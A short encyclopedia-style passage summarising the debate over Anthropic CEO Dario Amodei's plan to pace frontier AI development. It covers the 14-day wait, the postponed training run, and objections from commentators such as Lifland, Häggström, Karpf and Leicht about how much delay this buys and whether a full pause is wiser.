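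Anthropic itself has promised to wait only 14 days, as an experiment. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) attributes the gap to competition and pressure from investors. The company has also postponed training its next model by at least six weeks. Lifland estimates that this would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because research continues in the meantime.

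Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the industry to a car doing 90 km/h in thick fog somewhere near the Grand Canyon. Häggström earlier described Amodei's plan as slowing to 50, but now thinks that 85 is closer and that the driver should stop. The objection is strong if the threshold is fixed and people learn nothing in the extra time. Slowing down helps if the fog is lifting, or if the driver can then stop within the visible distance. Fourteen days for each of six generations of models would add at most 84 days, which is little time for safety research or legislation.

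Others object to the politics of the plan. Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that Amodei's proposals have had a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. Karpf argues that the industry cannot be trusted to restrain itself, and observes that Amodei did not delay Anthropic's stock-market listing despite his concern. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, is more sympathetic to the idea but complains that nobody has settled what "pacing" means or how to enforce it.

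Amodei rejects a full pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Leicht also thinks a pause would be a blunder if it meant resuming later in a worse position. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate a slowdown with China, resuming only if the talks failed. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than America's lead over China.
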